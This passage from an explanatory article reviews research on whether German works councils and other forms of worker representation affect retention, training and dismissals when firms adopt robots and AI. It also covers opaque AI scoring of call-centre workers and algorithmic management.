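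Works councils also seem to have protected some workers' pay. Workers in routine manual jobs who stayed at their plant earned about 3.5% more if it had a council, because plants without one cut these workers' wages. German works councils cannot bargain over general pay rises, but they can contest a decision to move someone to a lower pay grade.

The study also found that, among plants that adopted robots, training and productivity were higher in those with works councils than in similar plants without them. The table shows the differences.

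| Advantage of plants with works councils | Before the robots | Around their arrival | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff in training | 5 points | 14.5 points | 7 points |
| Value added per worker | 12% | 16% | 30% |

Only the training gap around the robots' arrival and the later productivity gap were statistically significant. These comparisons cover a few hundred plants at most, and Findeisen and colleagues say they do not prove cause and effect. The timing still suggests a causal link, because the training gap widened when the robots arrived and narrowed afterwards.

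Plants with works councils bought more large, fenced-off robots, which tend to be more productive, but they did not buy more robots per worker overall. The researchers suggest that a council makes an employer take account of some of the cost of displacing staff, so a machine has to bring larger gains to be worth buying. If so, a council would be more likely to lead an insurer to drop a claims system that barely paid for itself than a very good one.

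### What the robot study leaves out

The study measures who stayed, so the workers who left may include some who resigned as well as those who were dismissed. A good works council could persuade people to stay by improving their jobs. The researchers also calculated their margins of error from matched pairs of workers, although employers introduce robots plant by plant, so the result may be less certain than a sample of 17,721 people suggests.

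Earlier research found that companies usually add staff when they adopt robots, so a works council in a growing factory can ask for a welder to move to another line. The insurer wants AI so that it can employ fewer people, and its council may find no vacancy to propose. An estimate of four points could therefore be too optimistic for an AI restructuring.

The works councils made a difference only where employers could easily find replacements. Where workers were scarce, plants without a council kept just as many of their staff as those with one. If many insurers buy claims software in the same year, experienced handlers will be easy to hire, and a works council may matter more.

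Works councils also did not increase total employment in the plants that adopted robots. Plants with councils kept more of their existing workers but hired fewer new ones. This pattern favours a handler with ten years' service over someone who hopes to join the insurer next year. Consultation over AI would probably work in a similar way, because elected representatives answer to the existing staff.

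### Board seats and works councils

Research on codetermination often concerns employee representation on company boards rather than works councils. In larger German companies, employees also elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the top managers. These members can question the company's strategy, but they do not have the works council's right to block a monitoring tool.

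Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied worker representation on company boards. As Findeisen and colleagues summarise it, the study found that giving workers a role on the board can increase a company's capital investment rather than reduce it. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that worker representation drives investment away. But the study doesn't show what happens when a works council negotiates over software, so it isn't evidence for either side on that point.

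Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the research on both institutions in 2022 and concluded that the effects of works councils on workers and companies "remain an open research question". These effects are hard to isolate because researchers can rarely compare companies that acquired a council for reasons unrelated to their prospects with similar companies that did not acquire one.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

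Companies with works councils tend to be larger and more productive and to pay better, so if they keep more of their workers, the council may not be the reason. In 2015, only 9% of workers in German plants with five to 50 employees had a council, compared with 89% in plants with more than 500. A large insurer can move a surplus claims handler to its complaints department, but a broker with 12 employees has no such department.

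This selection bias can also make councils look less effective than they are. Staff may elect one because they expect job cuts, so a researcher might find more dismissals in workplaces with new councils. Differences in company age can also distort comparisons. Kohaut and Schnabel (2024) found in *The Demise of Works Councils in Germany* that the entry and exit of companies seemed to contribute to the decline in council coverage. Young companies are quicker to use generative AI, so a simple comparison could wrongly attribute older companies' slower adoption to works councils.

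Findeisen and colleagues dealt with much of this by matching workers on plant size, wages and experience. They also checked whether large or expanding plants explained the result, and still found higher retention at plants with a works council. But they could not randomly assign councils to plants. If plants with councils also had better managers, who planned the arrival of robots more carefully, some of the effect could be due to the managers.

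Comparing firms just above and just below a legal size threshold can come closer to a random comparison, because the firms should otherwise be much alike. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2022) uses this method in Italy, where workers have the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. The method suits studies of technology adoption better than studies of collective redundancies, which a firm of 16 people will seldom make.

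### Whether works councils slow down AI

German employers complain that codetermination delays software by months. If codetermination often kept companies from using AI, workplaces with a works council should use less AI than similar workplaces without one.

In *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) analysed an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces. The share using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to almost 25% in 2025. After controlling for size, age, industry and other characteristics, they found no statistically significant link between having a works council and using generative AI. The data on works councils and other characteristics came from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI cannot have led staff to elect these councils.

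In a regional analysis of the same survey, *Nutzung und Verwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in Betrieben in Baden-Württemberg*, Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) found that, among about 1,200 workplaces, those with a works council used AI more often. Workplace size may partly explain this, since large workplaces are more likely to have a council and 65% of those with at least 250 staff used generative AI, compared with 26% to 31% in the smaller size groups. Gasparro and Wiemann warn against treating such links as causal.

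Older research suggests the same. *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2022) found that, in a sample of more than 20,000 European establishments, those with employee representation made more use of advanced technology. It found no evidence of job losses. The robot study likewise found no sign that works councils hindered adoption.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that works councils keep AI out of German companies, but they don't settle the narrower complaint about months of delay. In Friedrich and Kagerl's survey, 90% of the workplaces that used generative AI relied on generally available tools, and only 16% used purchased models trained on their own data. A company that lets its staff use a chatbot counts as an AI user even if it has spent eight months negotiating over a scoring tool.

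Employers could also cite the survey's finding that workplaces covered by an industry-wide collective agreement were slightly less likely to use generative AI. Friedrich and Kagerl note that this fits earlier international research, in which companies with collective agreements often invested in software somewhat later but not necessarily less in the long run. These findings suggest that bargaining may delay the adoption of some technology, but they concern agreements with unions, not a works council's right to block monitoring.

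### How often works councils are really involved

A works council may also fail to change a decision because the employer never asked it. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed managers at 440 German companies with works councils in 2025 and interviewed council members at 233 of them. Only 35% of the councils said they were consulted while the company was planning new technology, as German law requires, and 53% were involved when it was introduced.

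About half of the works councils described a cooperative relationship with management. The others said they were not involved in planning, introducing or overseeing technology, and had to fight even for their existing legal rights.

Only 37% of works council members in companies that used AI said management had told them enough to understand the systems, up from 25% a year earlier. Just 17% of councils had used their right to an outside expert on AI. The share in dispute with management over what counts as AI rose from 22% to 28%, probably in part because the employer has to pay for the expert.

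The number of companies with an agreement on AI rose from four to 31. Among the 160 companies that took part in the survey in both years, it rose from two to 12, so the increase was not just due to a different sample. The survey did not establish whether these agreements changed how anyone was treated.

About a third of the companies reported slight job losses due to AI, and none reported massive losses. Among companies whose managers saw productivity gains, 82% used the time saved to improve products and reduce errors, 70% reduced overtime, and 40% reduced staff (managers could name more than one use). A works council evidently doesn't prevent an employer from using AI to cut jobs.

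Krzywdzinski and Wotschack had no companies without works councils for comparison, so their findings don't establish that councils are why most companies used the gains in other ways. They report that employees accept AI more readily where the council is involved, but they do not compare job losses between the cooperative companies and the rest. Böckler Impuls' *Noch kein abrupter Wandel der Arbeitswelt* (2026) describes research on AI in workplaces with codetermination. The researchers suspected that AI's effects on jobs were systematically different in these workplaces, and left open whether their findings applied to the rest of the economy.

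Outside Germany, an employer's claim to have consulted workers may not mean that ordinary staff had a say either. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms in an OECD survey said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, but that these firms mainly consulted managers.

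### Scores that workers cannot check

Employers already use AI to score nearly everything that some call-centre employees say. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% had their voices constantly recorded, typically with sentiment analysis software that rates the mood of a conversation. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can analyse all of them.

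The researchers also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that the software's ratings could change the variable part of workers' pay by up to 40%, so bad scores could cut a £250 monthly bonus by £100. Some workers had seen their scores fall after their employers introduced the software and could not find out why. Suppliers and managers said that the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but representatives suspected that it also reacted to tone and accent and might disadvantage neurodivergent staff.

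Those suspicions may be wrong, but if the employer does not disclose the criteria, a worker who wants a better score doesn't know whether to shorten her calls, apologise more often or change how she speaks. Many managers also seemed to have a limited understanding of the algorithms, so asking a supervisor might not help.

Employees in some centres could have a manager review a badly scored call, while those in others found this difficult. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. This supports giving people a usable right to review, though Pannini and Benassi report how fair workers considered the system, not whether the reviewed scores became more accurate.

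All eight centres had union representatives, but in many cases employers consulted them only after deciding to adopt AI, which left them little scope to influence how it would affect pay or discipline. Comparing these centres with similar ones in Germany, where works councils can block such a tool, would be a good test of whether that power leads to clearer scores.

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports, based on a 2024 European survey, that computer programs monitor the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocate tasks to 18% and set the working hours of 10%. Among employees whose jobs already demanded more than their time, support or autonomy allowed, those monitored by a program were more exhausted, reported more conflict between work and family life, and felt less engaged.

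The extra strain among monitored workers was small, and monitoring may not have caused it. Eurofound compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones, so its figures can't be used to compare the effects of open and secret scoring. They do suggest that representatives should ask about workloads before they discuss the details of a score. Automated task allocation made no difference to people in strained jobs, and automated scheduling may have helped them slightly, so a works council has little reason to treat all such software alike.

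According to TUAC, research from the Nordic countries shows that algorithmic management has weaker negative effects where workers have substantial influence over company decisions and take a meaningful part in introducing the system. Employers that share decisions may also be better employers in other ways, and this selection effect could explain some of the difference.

### Dismissals in AI restructurings

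None of these studies compares the number of dismissals an employer planned because of AI with the number it made after consulting, or shows whether representatives changed who was chosen for dismissal. The best indication that works councils help with retraining is the rise in training when robots arrived, but this may not hold for office work and AI.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes workers' say over new technology as a possible influence on AI that "remains largely unstudied". The institute's project combines German company records with new employer surveys to find out how works councils affect the kind of AI that firms adopt and how they use it.

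Individual companies could provide more direct evidence, but a fall in dismissals after consultation doesn't prove that consultation caused it. Suppose the insurer announces 60 dismissals and makes 40 after talks with its works council. The council might have saved 20 jobs, or the insurer might have expected to settle at 40 and started with a higher number. Alternatively, ten handlers might have resigned during the talks, and the insurer might have kept another ten to correct its software's mistakes after finding that it made too many.

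It is hard to tell whether consultation changed the outcome at the French publisher Infopro, which offered other jobs to 12 of its 19 sub-editors but might have done so anyway. The court-ordered tests at its subsidiary Gisi could be more informative. If they show that the tool can do the work of only four of the eight sub-editors there, and Gisi then keeps the other four, the link between the CSE's challenge and those four jobs would be fairly clear.

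A works council that has the employer's first forecast and pilot results should also record how many people resign during the talks, how many accept a transfer and how many still have a job a year later. A similar site without a works council would be the best comparison. Even without a comparison site, these records would show whether the employer changed its plan after receiving a particular proposal or had already changed it for another reason.

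The Oxford project runs until September 2028. By then, the EU may have settled the Quality Jobs Act, and many of the companies now introducing AI will have finished cutting staff.
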